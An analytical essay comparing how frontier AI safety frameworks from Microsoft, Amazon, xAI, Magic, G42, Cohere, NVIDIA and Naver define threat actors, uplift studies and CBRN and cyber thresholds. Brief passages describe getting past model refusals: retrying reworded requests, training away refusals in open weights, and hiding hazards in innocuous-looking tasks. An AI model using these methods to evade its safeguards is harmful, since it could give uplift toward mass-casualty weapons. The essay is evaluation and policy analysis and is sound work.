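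Microsoft first screens its models with general benchmarks in areas such as reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, which involve no threat actor. Only models that show frontier capabilities go on to a deeper assessment, and most will never reach it. Microsoft promises to publish the risk rating and relevant evaluations for those that do, taking care with hazardous or commercially sensitive details. These disclosures could show how it interprets its framework's wording. It has a growing range of models to apply that wording to, including the seven in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (November 2026).

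### Amazon's two actors

Amazon sets a single threshold for each danger instead of four levels. For CBRN weapons, its actor is the "non-subject matter expert", which describes the person only by what they are not. The term includes someone with no scientific training and excludes a chemist from a weapons laboratory, but it is unclear whether it includes nurses, biology graduates, physics professors or doctoral students a few months from finishing. The subject is also unclear, because CBRN covers four fields and an authority on nerve agents may know very little about reactors.

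The word "a" makes this worse, since it could mean a typical non-expert or any non-expert. If it means any non-expert, the most skilled one matters most, since they will usually be the first to succeed. The meaning then depends on where expertise begins, which Amazon's framework doesn't specify.

Amazon describes the cyber actor more clearly, as a "moderately skilled actor" such as someone with "undergraduate level understanding of offensive cyber activities or operations". Unlike Microsoft's "STEM education", this specifies both a level and a subject. It also refers to understanding rather than a degree, so a self-taught hacker can qualify. To reach the threshold, the model must enable this person both to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and to automate their exploitation.

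Amazon's own staff have not always kept to the phrase. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) first describes the cyber threshold as enabling "a non-expert", but later gives a verdict about "moderately skilled actors". A tester who followed the first wording might recruit beginners, who would probably get less out of the model than moderately skilled people would.

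### "Reliably produce and deploy"

Amazon's CBRN threshold also requires that the actor be able to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, which makes the threshold harder to reach whoever the actor is.

Suppose 200 people try to make a weapon, and a model raises each person's chance of success from zero to 5%. About ten of them would succeed. A method that works 5% of the time isn't reliable, but ten successful attacks would be a catastrophe. The danger to the public depends on both the number of attempts and each attempt's chance of success, and "reliably" describes only the chance of success.

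"Produce and deploy" adds to the difficulty because the actor has to succeed at both stages. If a model raises the chance of producing a weapon from 1% to 60%, while the chance of deploying it stays at 10%, the chance of doing both rises from 0.1% to 6%. The actor would still usually fail, even though the model made production far more likely.

Without Amazon's reliability requirement, one lucky volunteer in a trial might be enough to put a model over the threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) compared Amazon's framework with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and with American government guidance, and found that only Amazon had an explicit reliability requirement for CBRN weapons. Microsoft, which the paper didn't include, has none either.

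### Floors and ceilings

The same paper, from July 2026, defines a non-subject matter expert, which Amazon's framework does not do. The term means someone with "some, albeit minimal, technical education or training" in a relevant science, and the paper sets a minimum and a maximum for each kind of weapon. Its authors come from Amazon and from Nemesys Insights, a firm that tests Amazon's models for CBRN risks.

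| Weapon | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished degree in chemistry or a related field |
| Biological | One college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or similar | An unfinished degree in biology or a related life science |
| Radiological | One college-level course covering radiation | An unfinished degree in physics or a related field, with relevant coursework |
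| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

For the first two, professional or recreational experience equivalent to an unfinished degree also counts as the maximum. Advanced classes at an American high school can meet the minimum.

This is by far the most exact description of an actor from either company, specific enough for a university to recruit from. It is also much narrower than the phrase it defines. A physics professor who never took a biology course would be too unskilled for the biological group, as would someone whose only college biology was anatomy. The chemical group excludes new chemistry graduates because they are too skilled.

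Gupta and colleagues leave out untrained people because they think such people couldn't act on a model's instructions and would fail at every stage. That is plausible for a model that only gives advice, but it will become less plausible if models get better at detecting what a user doesn't understand or can do more of the work themselves.

Their reasons for leaving out people above the maximum are less convincing. They argue that medium- and high-skilled actors already know enough to plan or carry out an attack without a model. This may be true of a weapons scientist, but it seems unlikely to be true of everyone with a bachelor's degree in chemistry. They also argue that including such people would inflate the measured effect. It shouldn't in a trial with a control group, because both groups would include equally skilled people. If anything, people who could succeed without help would make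 the measured uplift smaller.

Microsoft evidently disagrees about the graduate, since its high level exists partly because a model might give someone with a STEM education meaningful uplift toward a known threat. The two companies' actors overlap in places. For example, a mathematics graduate who took one chemistry course would fit both descriptions. But the people most likely to reach Microsoft's threshold first, such as chemistry and biology graduates, are missing from the matching groups in Amazon's study.

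"Low-skill" also means different things in different companies' trials. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's uplift study for Llama 3, in which teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. The low-skill teams had no formal training, while the moderate-skill teams had some training and practical experience. Meta found no significant uplift. Gupta and colleagues also call their participants low-skill, but Meta's low-skill volunteers would have qualified only for the nuclear group in that study.

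### What a transcript leaves out

Schooling has advantages as a measure of skill. A tester can check a person's education in minutes, and two testers who check the same transcript will usually agree. Governments also count graduates, so an analyst can estimate how many people meet an educational threshold, which isn't possible with a term like "moderately skilled".

The main problem is that much of what an attacker needs isn't taught in courses. Laboratory work depends on practice, and two students with identical grades may differ enormously in how well they do it. An attacker also has to buy materials without attracting attention and avoid arrest. Meta's Llama 3 study allowed for this by counting experience in "science or operations". Amazon's education limits don't, although Gupta and colleagues found that the distinction between science and operations mattered. In their chemical scenario,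 the model did not improve the science in people's plans, but it improved some operational parts when they used it to revise a plan they had already written.

Both companies' thresholds also omit skill with chatbots. Somebody who can break a problem into questions and notice when an answer looks wrong will get more from a model than a classmate with the same degree who can't. Gupta and colleagues evidently thought this mattered, because they tried to spread participants' experience with language models evenly across their groups.

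One person's education is also a poor guide to what a group can do. The Frontier Model Forum found that most frameworks share a biological weapons threshold covering "individuals or groups", but Microsoft and Amazon each describe a single actor. A chemistry student and a friend who used to work for a shipping company may be more dangerous together than Microsoft's or Amazon's wording suggests.

### Who took part in Amazon's tests

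Amazon has published reports on two of its models, and the first hardly discusses the threat actor. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) mentions uplift studies in its introduction, but no non-experts took part in the CBRN evaluation it describes. Nemesys Insights wrote or selected 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts blind-scored each answer for accuracy, completeness and safety.

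Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 prompts, including 44 that the experts thought it definitely should not have answered. The answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model's ability was "necessary but not sufficient" to reach the threshold for biological threats. To reach this conclusion, experts had to imagine what a non-expert could do with the answers, which is difficult for people who no longer remember what it was like not to know the subject.

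The prompts were also all about biology. Krishna and colleagues report little on the other three kinds of weapon, apart from a multiple-choice test that covered chemistry. Because the model was still refusing some requests, its scores don't show its full capability, which Amazon's framework requires testers to find out first.

For cyber, Amazon's own security teams tried to get Nova Premier to write malware that could evade detection and to find flaws in old versions of open-source software, and concluded that its guardrails held up well. These testers were professionals, not people with an undergraduate's understanding, and they mostly measured the safeguards.

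The January 2026 report on Nova 2.0 Lite describes a much larger effort, an uplift study that Nemesys ran with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys judged the model to be below the "overall" CBRN threshold but found a meaningful improvement in the scientific and technical parts of radiological attack plans. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. The report doesn't describe the participants' education, so it's unclear whether they were beginners or nearly experts.

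Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, while expert virologists average about 22%. This score is relevant to whether the model can provide "expert-level" instruction, but not to whether a non-expert could follow it.

Expert red teams did the human part of the cyber evaluation. They had the model attack practice networks alone, then with extra context, and then with a person working alongside it, and saw only a marginal improvement, in cloud security. The model had also solved 10% of 40 hacking challenges without guidance and 15% with it. Krishna and colleagues report no trial with moderately skilled people, so the conclusion that the model would not enable moderately skilled actors rests on its weak results and expert judgment. That conclusion is probably right for a model this weak, but the same method would be less reassuring for a stronger one.

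### The study with 527 participants

The July paper is the only case where the description of the threat actor clearly determined the test's design. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, checked the coursework of those who registered, and split the final 527 participants into three groups. One group planned an attack using only the internet, and another planned one with the model. The third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with its help on the second. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

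The study also supplied details that Amazon's threshold leaves out. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, participants played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, they played a smuggler with $75,000 who had to acquire material for a weapon and move it abroad, but did not have to build or use the weapon. Because the first day's session lasted only six hours and a real attacker might have months, the experts were told not to mark plans down for being brief.

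An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and worth at least 10% of the scale. It also had to appear both when people planned from scratch with the model and when they revised an existing plan. The last requirement is odd, because a real attacker needs the model to help in only one of these ways.

Gupta and colleagues then set a numerical threshold for "reliably", using the success rate of real attempts in databases of past plots and thefts. The experts' average estimate for the model-assisted plans had to reach that rate.

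| Weapon | Delivery: historical rate | Delivery: experts' estimate | Mass casualties: historical rate | Mass casualties: experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 55% | 11% | 3% | 11% |
| Biological | 26% | 7% | 4% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | 7% | 23% | 2% | 21% |
| Nuclear (smuggling only) | 17% | 8% | Not assessed | Not assessed |

By this standard, a radiological attack can count as "reliable" even if it fails 93% of the time, while a chemical attack that works half the time does not. Some of the historical rates are based on very few cases (3 of 42 radiological plots), and the attackers' training varied widely. The rates also seem to measure something different from the experts' estimates. Only about one in twenty past releases of a chemical agent caused 100 or more casualties, yet the experts thought the chemical plans were as likely to cause mass casualties as to deliver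 the weapon at all.

The model passed the test for expert-level instruction with all four kinds of weapon, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Those plans also passed both reliability tests, so they met every condition in the paper. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless summarize the result as "below threshold overall", with radiological slightly above. Amazon's threshold concerns "a CBRN weapon", which includes a radiological one, and does not mention an overall result.

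Gupta and colleagues don't name the model. It may have been Nova 2.0 Lite, because Nemesys was involved in both studies and both found uplift only for radiological weapons, but the participant numbers don't match. If it was, Amazon told the public in its January report that the model was within the safety thresholds when, on a literal reading, it had reached one before the extra safeguards. The practical difference is small here, because Amazon's framework allows such a model to be released with safeguards, and Gupta and colleagues report that their model no longer exceeded the thresholds after further training and better filters. But Amazon also requires staff to tell senior leaders about any model that exceeds a threshold, so it matters who decides what "overall" means.

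### Ergo and the next evaluation

Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least once a year. It still relied on the original version in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (October 2025), and Gupta and colleagues cited the same version in July 2026. The more exact definition of a non-expert therefore exists only in a research paper, and Amazon could use a different one next time without changing its policy.

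Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December with its weights free to download. The model does better than some leading proprietary models of the previous generation on Amazon's own programming tests. Amazon's framework commits the company to publishing information about each frontier model's safety evaluation in connection with the model's launch.

Downloadable weights complicate the idea of a non-expert. When a model runs on Amazon's servers, the company can filter what people ask and watch for suspicious use, as it did after the radiological finding. Someone who downloads Ergo can run it without those filters, and may be able to train away its refusals. Removing refusals takes skill with AI rather than chemistry or biology, and one skilled person can share the altered model with others. An evaluation of Ergo should therefore assume that a chemistry student who knows no machine learning can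 get a version that doesn't refuse.

Ergo could also affect Microsoft's ratings, because Microsoft may measure uplift against tools that include "currently available open-weights models." Any help that Ergo gives a STEM graduate could now be part of the baseline for Microsoft's next model.

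## xAI: test scores in place of named actors

Microsoft and Amazon each describe a person and leave evaluators to find tests that show whether a model would help that person. xAI, the developer of Grok, began with the tests. Its first drafts listed six, with space for a maximum score on each, so xAI did not need to describe anyone. It later replaced the maximum scores with a limit on how often Grok may answer dangerous requests, and by June 2026 it had removed that limit too.

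| Version | Numerical limit for misuse | Who might misuse the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 February 2025 (drafts) | Placeholder scores on six tests | Nobody, apart from a passing mention of cyber "attackers" |
| 20 August 2025 | Grok answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries | "bad actors", "a malicious actor" |
| 30 December 2025 | The same | The same |
| 30 June 2026 | None | "malicious actors"; for cyber, also "state-level adversaries", "less sophisticated actors" and well-resourced groups |

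Until 2026, the only actor xAI described by anything more than bad intent was a thief, the "motivated non-state actor" who might steal its model. (The company has since become part of SpaceX, as Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, explains, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) uses its latest trading name. The frameworks all call it xAI.)

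### Six tests with placeholder scores

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* of 10 February 2025 raises the concern that AI could "lower the barrier to entry" for developing CBRN or cyber weapons, but doesn't specify for whom. It focuses on requests that could lead to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and proposes to test Grok with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers.

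A benchmark threshold does not need to specify a threat actor because no step in applying it involves a user. Testers give the model the questions, mark its answers, and compare its percentage of correct answers with the limit.

| Test | Placeholder limit | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test: practical laboratory virology | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists, 35.4% for the best language models |
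| WMDP-Bio: hazardous biology knowledge | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA: repairing laboratory protocols | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench: finding mistakes in protocols | 20% | 38.4% for experts |
| Cybench: hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for the leading model |
| WMDP-Cyber: hazardous cyber knowledge | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

xAI wrote each limit as "X%" with an example beside it, and meant to choose the real numbers later. All six examples are lower than the reference scores, and on four of the tests existing AI models had already exceeded them.

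It would be strange for xAI to plan a new model that knew less than GPT-4. xAI may instead have meant to test Grok with its safeguards on, since a line near the end of the draft calls safeguards adequate "only if" Grok's performance is within the thresholds. Grok could then know the answers as long as it didn't give them. But the virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the same test. To stay under 15%, a knowledgeable Grok would have to refuse many questions that ordinary virologists ask.

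Ten days later, in the second version of the draft, xAI added an exemption that let Grok answer a dangerous request if the information was already easy to get, "including by an internet search". This sets a baseline for a single request but, like the thresholds, doesn't specify whose abilities it assumes. Some people can find information more easily than others, and a virologist, for example, knows which terms to search for and which results to ignore.

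### What a score of 15% leaves out

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Expert virologists wrote the questions, and many include images. Experts averaged only 22.1%, even on questions in their own subfields.

A model that scores 15% is therefore about two-thirds as accurate as an expert on these questions. The score measures the model, and the experts are only a baseline. The people xAI is worried about helping are presumably less skilled than the experts, and the draft gives no score for them, with or without Grok.

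Suppose a biology student would score 3% alone (an invented figure). By copying the answers of a model that scores 15%, she could match its score, but a copied answer won't fix a real experiment unless she can describe what went wrong and carry out the repair. A virologist who scores 22% alone might gain nothing from the same model if it only gets right the questions she can already answer. If it gets right the ones she can't, she could reach as much as 37%. The model's overall score doesn't distinguish these cases.

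Leaving the actor out of a threshold can change how a model is judged. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on this test, nearly double xAI's placeholder. But Amazon's threshold concerns what a non-expert could do, and Amazon judged the model to be below it overall.

### August 2025: a limit on answers

xAI had promised an updated framework within three months. It took six. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), five of the six February tests remain on the list but no longer have limits. The new limit for misuse applies to a set of biology and chemistry queries that xAI wrote with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Grok must answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted ones. (A second limit, on how often Grok lies under pressure, concerns loss of control.)

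A threshold on the answer rate limits how often a model answers restricted queries with its safeguards on. A capability threshold limits what the model can do, which testers normally measure with its safeguards off. A highly capable model that refuses 97% of restricted queries would fail a capability threshold but pass one on the answer rate, while a weak model that attempts every question would do the opposite.

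Grok 4 was closer to the brilliant model. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published the same day as the framework, reports that the developer version scored 60% on the text-only virology questions and the consumer version scored 71%. Grok 4 also exceeded the February placeholders on the four other tests that xAI repeated. All these tests were run without safeguards. With safeguards, Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests, but it complied with 14% of the malicious tasks in a separate test of AI agents.

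xAI argues in the card that a high score shows greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk". That is fair if the refusals hold. But the thousands of requests covered crime in general, and the card has no separate answer rate for the SecureBio queries, which is the number the threshold depends on.

The actor still matters under an answer-rate limit, because some people try harder than others to get around a refusal. If every rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of success, somebody who tried 20 times would get an answer about 64% of the time. Real refusals are probably less random than that, but patience and skill at tricking chatbots still matter, and the threshold doesn't specify how persistent the tester should be. It also stays at one in 20 however capable the model becomes, even though the answers that get through become more useful.

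xAI did describe the attacker's work in some detail. It lists five steps with which Grok should not give substantial help: planning an attack, getting around controls on supplies, obtaining dangerous materials, understanding what makes a pathogen spread or kill, and carrying out the laboratory methods. Filters look for these topics in users' conversations. Some entries hint at an actor. Anyone who has to evade export controls, or do high-containment work in "unapproved facilities", probably isn't a government with its own laboratories. xAI never draws that conclusion, though, and the filters apply to everyone except users it has vetted.

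xAI gave no number for cyberattacks. Outside testers had found its models less capable than "a human professional", so the company relied on the models' ordinary refusals. As with virology, the comparison with a professional measures the model's ability without describing the attacker.

### December 2025: California's definition

xAI kept both numerical limits in the December version and changed its definition of a catastrophe. The hundred deaths gave way to the definition in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, under which a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. For CBRN weapons, the model must have contributed by providing "expert-level assistance". This describes the helper and leaves the recipient open, so by borrowing the definition xAI still didn't have to decide whom it was worried about.

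The answer-rate limit was still in force when xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April. In it, xAI says its filter refuses "almost all" direct requests about restricted chemistry and biology, so Grok probably met the limit. Nobody outside the company can check this without a figure.

### June 2026: more actors and no numbers

xAI's current framework is its first to mention several kinds of actor, but for CBRN weapons it refers only to "malicious actors", for whom AI could lower the barrier to entry. "Malicious" describes intent but not capability, so the term covers both a teenager with a grudge and a national weapons program. "Barrier to entry" suggests newcomers, but in the same sentence xAI worries about AI helping people overcome bottlenecks quickly, which would also benefit those who have already started.

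In its fuller cyber passage, xAI expects misuse by "independent malicious actors and state-level adversaries". It writes that frontier models set up as agents can already give "meaningful uplift" in scouting targets, developing exploits and planning operations. This lowers barriers for "less sophisticated actors" and could speed up well-resourced ones, including advanced persistent threat groups (skilled hacking teams, often backed by states, that stay inside a network for a long time).

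Microsoft's framework treats meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium skilled attacker as part of what makes a model high risk. xAI's framework makes a similar statement about "less sophisticated actors", but it doesn't affect xAI's obligations, because the measures listed after it, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring, apply whichever actors benefit.

The trigger for a measure is the user's request. Grok applies heightened safeguards to prompts that "demonstrate intent" to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction. Earlier versions of the framework required only that a prompt pose a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of such an outcome. Read literally, the new wording covers an attacker who reveals a plan but not one who asks what look like ordinary research questions.

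The document no longer contains any numerical thresholds. xAI removed the one-in-20 limit, the limit on lying, the casualty and damage figures, the five steps and the names of all the benchmarks. The remaining figures cover matters such as how often to do a full risk assessment (at least once a year). xAI still refers to deciding "whether a threshold has been reached", but the framework doesn't contain one that a reader could apply.

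xAI's framework also mentions "risk tiers" once. xAI reviews the tiers for each category of risk when it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The framework doesn't say how many tiers there are or what would put a model in one. xAI may have defined them in an unpublished document.

The phrase comes from the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for the tiers to be measurable. A template from METR (2025), based partly on the code, has developers compare the results of their risk assessments with the tiers. OpenAI devotes a section of its own *Frontier Governance Framework* to them, arranged by type of risk. Readers of xAI's framework have nothing to compare a result with. (xAI also received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but that covers much more than its framework.)

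### The "already-trained actor"

xAI's most specific description of somebody who might misuse Grok is outside its framework. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from July, the company calls the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry "solid but sub-threshold". It takes this to mean "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test, and the card doesn't state the threshold.

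A month later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported a score of 67.4%. xAI says this model is below the safety thresholds in its framework, but the June version it cites contains no thresholds. If xAI has an unpublished threshold for this test, it must be above 67.4%, which is more than three times the expert score and more than four times the placeholder of February 2025.

The new actor phrase is hard to interpret because xAI doesn't specify the training. If it means years of work with dangerous viruses, the person may well have little to learn from Grok. If it means a biology degree and some laboratory experience, limited uplift is a surprising conclusion about a model that answers three times as many virology questions correctly as the average expert. People with that background seem the most likely to benefit from the model, since they can follow its advice but couldn't have worked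 it out themselves.

Only a trial with untrained people could show how much a model helps them. xAI lists human uplift studies among the methods it may use, but the biology sections of both model cards contain only tests of the model and no conclusion about untrained people.

### Can outsiders check the score?

The best argument for xAI's original approach is that readers can agree on whether a score of 16% exceeds a 15% limit, while they may disagree about whether a laboratory technician is "moderately skilled". Researchers with access to the model and the questions can repeat the test quickly, without recruiting volunteers or asking experts to imagine being beginners. A limit on the model also covers attackers nobody thought to describe. The Seoul commitments call for thresholds that let people assess whether a model has breached them. The February table, with real numbers filled in, would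 have met that request better than most of the actor phrases in other companies' frameworks.

Published scores for the same model can vary. Grok 4 has at least three on the virology test: 60% and 71% in the August 2025 card, and 55% in the Grok 4.20 card. The August tests left out questions with images, which may explain some of the difference. If the limit were 58%, Grok 4 would be over it in two of these results and under it in the third. A numerical threshold therefore has to specify the version of the test and how the model is tested, which is tedious but still much easier than defining "moderate skill".

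Refusal rates depend even more on the questions. In xAI's own tests, Grok 4.6 refused 100% of dangerous biology queries. LatchBio, an outside firm, gave it 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research but hid the hazard, for example in mislabeled files. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of these and completed 64.8% of the routine tasks, according to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026). That was the best overall result of any model LatchBio tested, but far short of refusing 19 out of 20. Both refusal rates can be right, because the hazards in LatchBio's tasks were much harder to spot. Outsiders therefore can't learn much from a limit of one in 20 on a question set that xAI keeps private.

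xAI has therefore given up most of what made its approach attractive. It went from public tests with provisional limits to a private test with a firm limit, and then to no published limit at all. Outsiders can still measure Grok, as LatchBio did, and Deutscher reports that SpaceX advertises record results on LatchBio's benchmark for Grok 4.7, the model it released in September. They just can't tell whether a result crosses a line.

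### Choosing the number

The main objection to benchmark thresholds is that a score doesn't show who could carry out an attack with the model's help. A sensible reason to set the limit at 15% on the virology test, rather than 10% or 40%, would be that the model starts to make a dangerous difference to a particular kind of person at that score. A doctoral student might be able to rescue a failed experiment with a model that scores 30%, while somebody who has never worked in a laboratory might fail even with one that scores 90%. Unless the developer has a particular actor in mind, its choice of limit is arbitrary.

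If xAI doesn't write down which actor it has in mind, nobody can tell whether a later change reflects new evidence or convenience. xAI may have good reasons for no longer treating 15% as a possible limit. The Grok 4.20 card says that the human scores on these tests probably underestimate experts with experience of the exact problem, so a model that beats those scores may be less impressive than it looks. But this argument is about how Grok compares with experts, and it doesn't help anyone work out what a less skilled person could do with Grok's answers.

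## NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver, Magic and later publishers

xAI could leave the threat actor out of its early thresholds because testers can apply a maximum score without imagining a user. NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver also leave the actor out, but they rate hazards, customers or services instead. Magic, which develops coding models, and G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, still grade the attacker's skill, at least for some threats.

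### Magic and G42: grading the attacker's skill

Magic's AGI Readiness Policy, which METR quotes, describes a hacker in more detail than any framework discussed so far. The hacker is a "talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" who spends three months and $1 million on computing power. Under the policy, a model is dangerous if it gives this person a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure.

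This description covers skill, time and money, and a university could find volunteers who fit it. An assessor still has to decide how talented the student should be and whether a substantial chance means one in ten or one in two.

The budget causes a bigger problem, because the result can depend on how many attempts the assessor allows. If, to use invented figures, one attack attempt costs $500 in computing and has a one in 1,000 chance of working, a student with $1 million can afford 2,000 attempts. The chance that at least one works is about 86%, provided the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. An assessor who gave each volunteer a single attempt would find that the model almost never succeeds, while one who let them spend the whole budget would put the same model over the threshold. The student's own skill would hardly matter in either case. Magic presumably has in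 mind a student with a wealthy backer, since few undergraduates have $1 million for computing.

Magic also covers experts. A model reaches this threshold if it cuts a "malicious expert actor's" costs for discovering unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure by at least a factor of ten. This is a sensible way to include people who could succeed without the model, but Magic doesn't specify what to compare the new cost with. If assessors compare it with the cost using the previous model, two successive models could each cut the cost of attacks by a factor of four, or 16 overall, without either reaching the threshold.

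Magic's threshold for biological weapons, like Microsoft's, considers both the actor's skill and the novelty of the threat. A model reaches it if a "non-expert malicious actor" can synthesize a viable pandemic agent, or if an expert can synthesize a novel biological threat. Magic doesn't define either type of actor. It requires only synthesis, which is easier to reach than Amazon's "reliably produce and deploy". However, a model that helped a beginner grow anthrax would probably not count, because anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person.

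Magic calls its levels "illustrative" and promised to develop detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models. METR notes that Magic relies heavily on benchmarks, so an assessor may have to turn a test score into a judgment about what an undergraduate could do, a difficulty that also arises with xAI's framework.

G42's threshold describes a model that enables "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, for example by giving detailed advice or automating biological processes. The word "only" makes this clearer than Amazon's "non-subject matter expert", because it excludes biology graduates. It also makes the threshold laxer, since a model that could guide a final-year biology student but not a first-year one wouldn't reach it. G42 has an alternative condition that doesn't specify an actor, but it covers only novel weapons with much greater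 potential for damage.

Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025) dates the framework to 6 February 2025. G42 describes no actor in its cyberattack threshold. A model meets the threshold if it can automate powerful operations against "unsecured or secured targets", which seems to mean any target, in a way that could cause critical damage. G42's online summary describes the biological threshold only as "potential misuse in biological weapon development" and omits the beginner mentioned in the full framework.

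### Cohere: malicious or unintentional

Some developers describe threat actors only by their intent. xAI's current framework refers to "malicious actors", and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, does something similar in its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework (2025). Cohere lists four example harms, labels each "malicious" or "unintentional", and rates the likelihood and severity of each in the setting where customers use the model.

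Cohere labels it malicious when somebody prompts a model for code that could spread malware, and rates the severity high to very high. It rates the likelihood "low in enterprise contexts", because employers typically control how staff use company tools. It gives a medium to high likelihood to a model accidentally writing insecure code for a company's developers.

The assessor therefore has to judge the user's intent and the employer's controls but not the user's skill, even though an office worker who can't program and a professional developer would get very different results from the same malicious request.

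Two assessors could also disagree about intent, because a bank's security team may ask for malware to test the bank's defenses, using the same prompt as a criminal. The assessors could disagree about likelihood too, depending on whether they consider one customer or all of them. If one employee in 100,000 would try to write malware in a given year (another invented figure), a company with 2,000 staff can reasonably ignore the risk, but there would be about 50 attempts that year across customers with five million staff in total.

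### NVIDIA: a formula for hazards

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out NVIDIA's method, which has applied in its current form since August 2025. Neither of the method's two stages requires the assessor to describe an attacker.

In the preliminary stage, the assessor rates the model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy. The highest of the three scores becomes the model's risk category. For example, a model for discovering molecules scores 3 for capability. It also scores 3 for intended use if NVIDIA intends it for healthcare, and 1 for autonomy if customers only send it queries. That model would be in category 3, where engineers document their safeguards and test results and review them periodically. A category 4 model would need approval from a business leader, and a category 5 model would need approval from a committee.

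A chemist who wanted to make a new poison might find this model very useful, but that possibility doesn't affect the category because poisoning people isn't the model's intended use.

In the detailed stage, the assessor scores each hazard with a formula:

Risk = likelihood × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Likelihood ranges from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms is 0.5, 1 or 2. The total ranges from 1 to 64, with higher scores for hazards that are permanent, sudden, hard to detect and random.

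The formula has no term for the actor, but an assessor must have an actor in mind to estimate likelihood. For example, two assessors might consider the hazard that somebody uses a model to make a toxin, and agree that the harm would be permanent (2), rapid (1), hard to detect (1) and random (2), so that the risk score is likelihood × 3 × 3. One imagines a trained chemist and chooses "medium probability", for a score of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The other imagines a beginner and chooses "very low probability", for a score of 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. Both have followed the instructions, but a reader couldn't tell from the scores why they disagree.

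The formula also has no term for the number of victims. A poisoning that kills one person can get the same score as one that kills ten thousand, because death is permanent in both cases. The option closest to a measure of size is "localized", which is listed under predictability.

Simkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that could spread disinformation. The model scores 49 before safeguards and 5 after. The scale can't produce a 49, since the nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. This is a small error in a template, but it suggests that nobody used the formula to calculate the example's score.

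NVIDIA doesn't explain why it leaves out threat actors. The closest it comes is saying that it isn't currently developing frontier models, which it defines as exceeding "the most advanced models currently in existence". Under that definition, a model that only matched the best available wouldn't count, however dangerous it was. The scoring table is more cautious. It puts any model with a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" in category 5, where the committee has to approve a detailed assessment. NVIDIA does list CBRN weapons and cyberattacks among the possible hazards and has experts try to provoke dangerous answers. This testing presumably involves thinking about attackers, but the framework doesn't specify which ones.

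### Naver: who might be harmed

The South Korean internet company Naver published its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* on 7 July 2026. The framework lists users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem" as those Naver wants to protect. It pairs each of these with each of three values (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination) to get nine kinds of risk.

The assessor first checks whether a service belongs to a "special domain", meaning the high-impact uses defined in South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. If it does, the assessor then considers how strongly it could affect the protected people and values. A special-domain service with a high impact needs an assessment before launch and further safety evaluations afterwards. For all other services, the assessor also considers how widely people will use them. Naver sets safety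 measures in advance for services with broad uses, but relies more on fixing problems after launch for narrow, low-impact services.

A general search assistant would be outside the special domain but have a broad scope. If somebody used it to plan a chemical attack, Naver's scheme would cover the danger under "members of society" and "life and physical safety". But an assessor would only think of this danger by imagining such a user, which Naver doesn't prompt assessors to do. Two assessors could therefore give the same assistant different impact ratings, depending on which users they imagined.

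Naver's earlier framework was closer to those of other developers. When announcing it in June 2024, Naver (2024) named two risks, "severe disempowerment of the human species" and "misuse". METR gives biochemical weapons as an example of the misuse that framework covered. The 2026 version mentions neither biochemical weapons nor cyberattacks, although Naver describes its new categories as a refinement of the old misuse risks.

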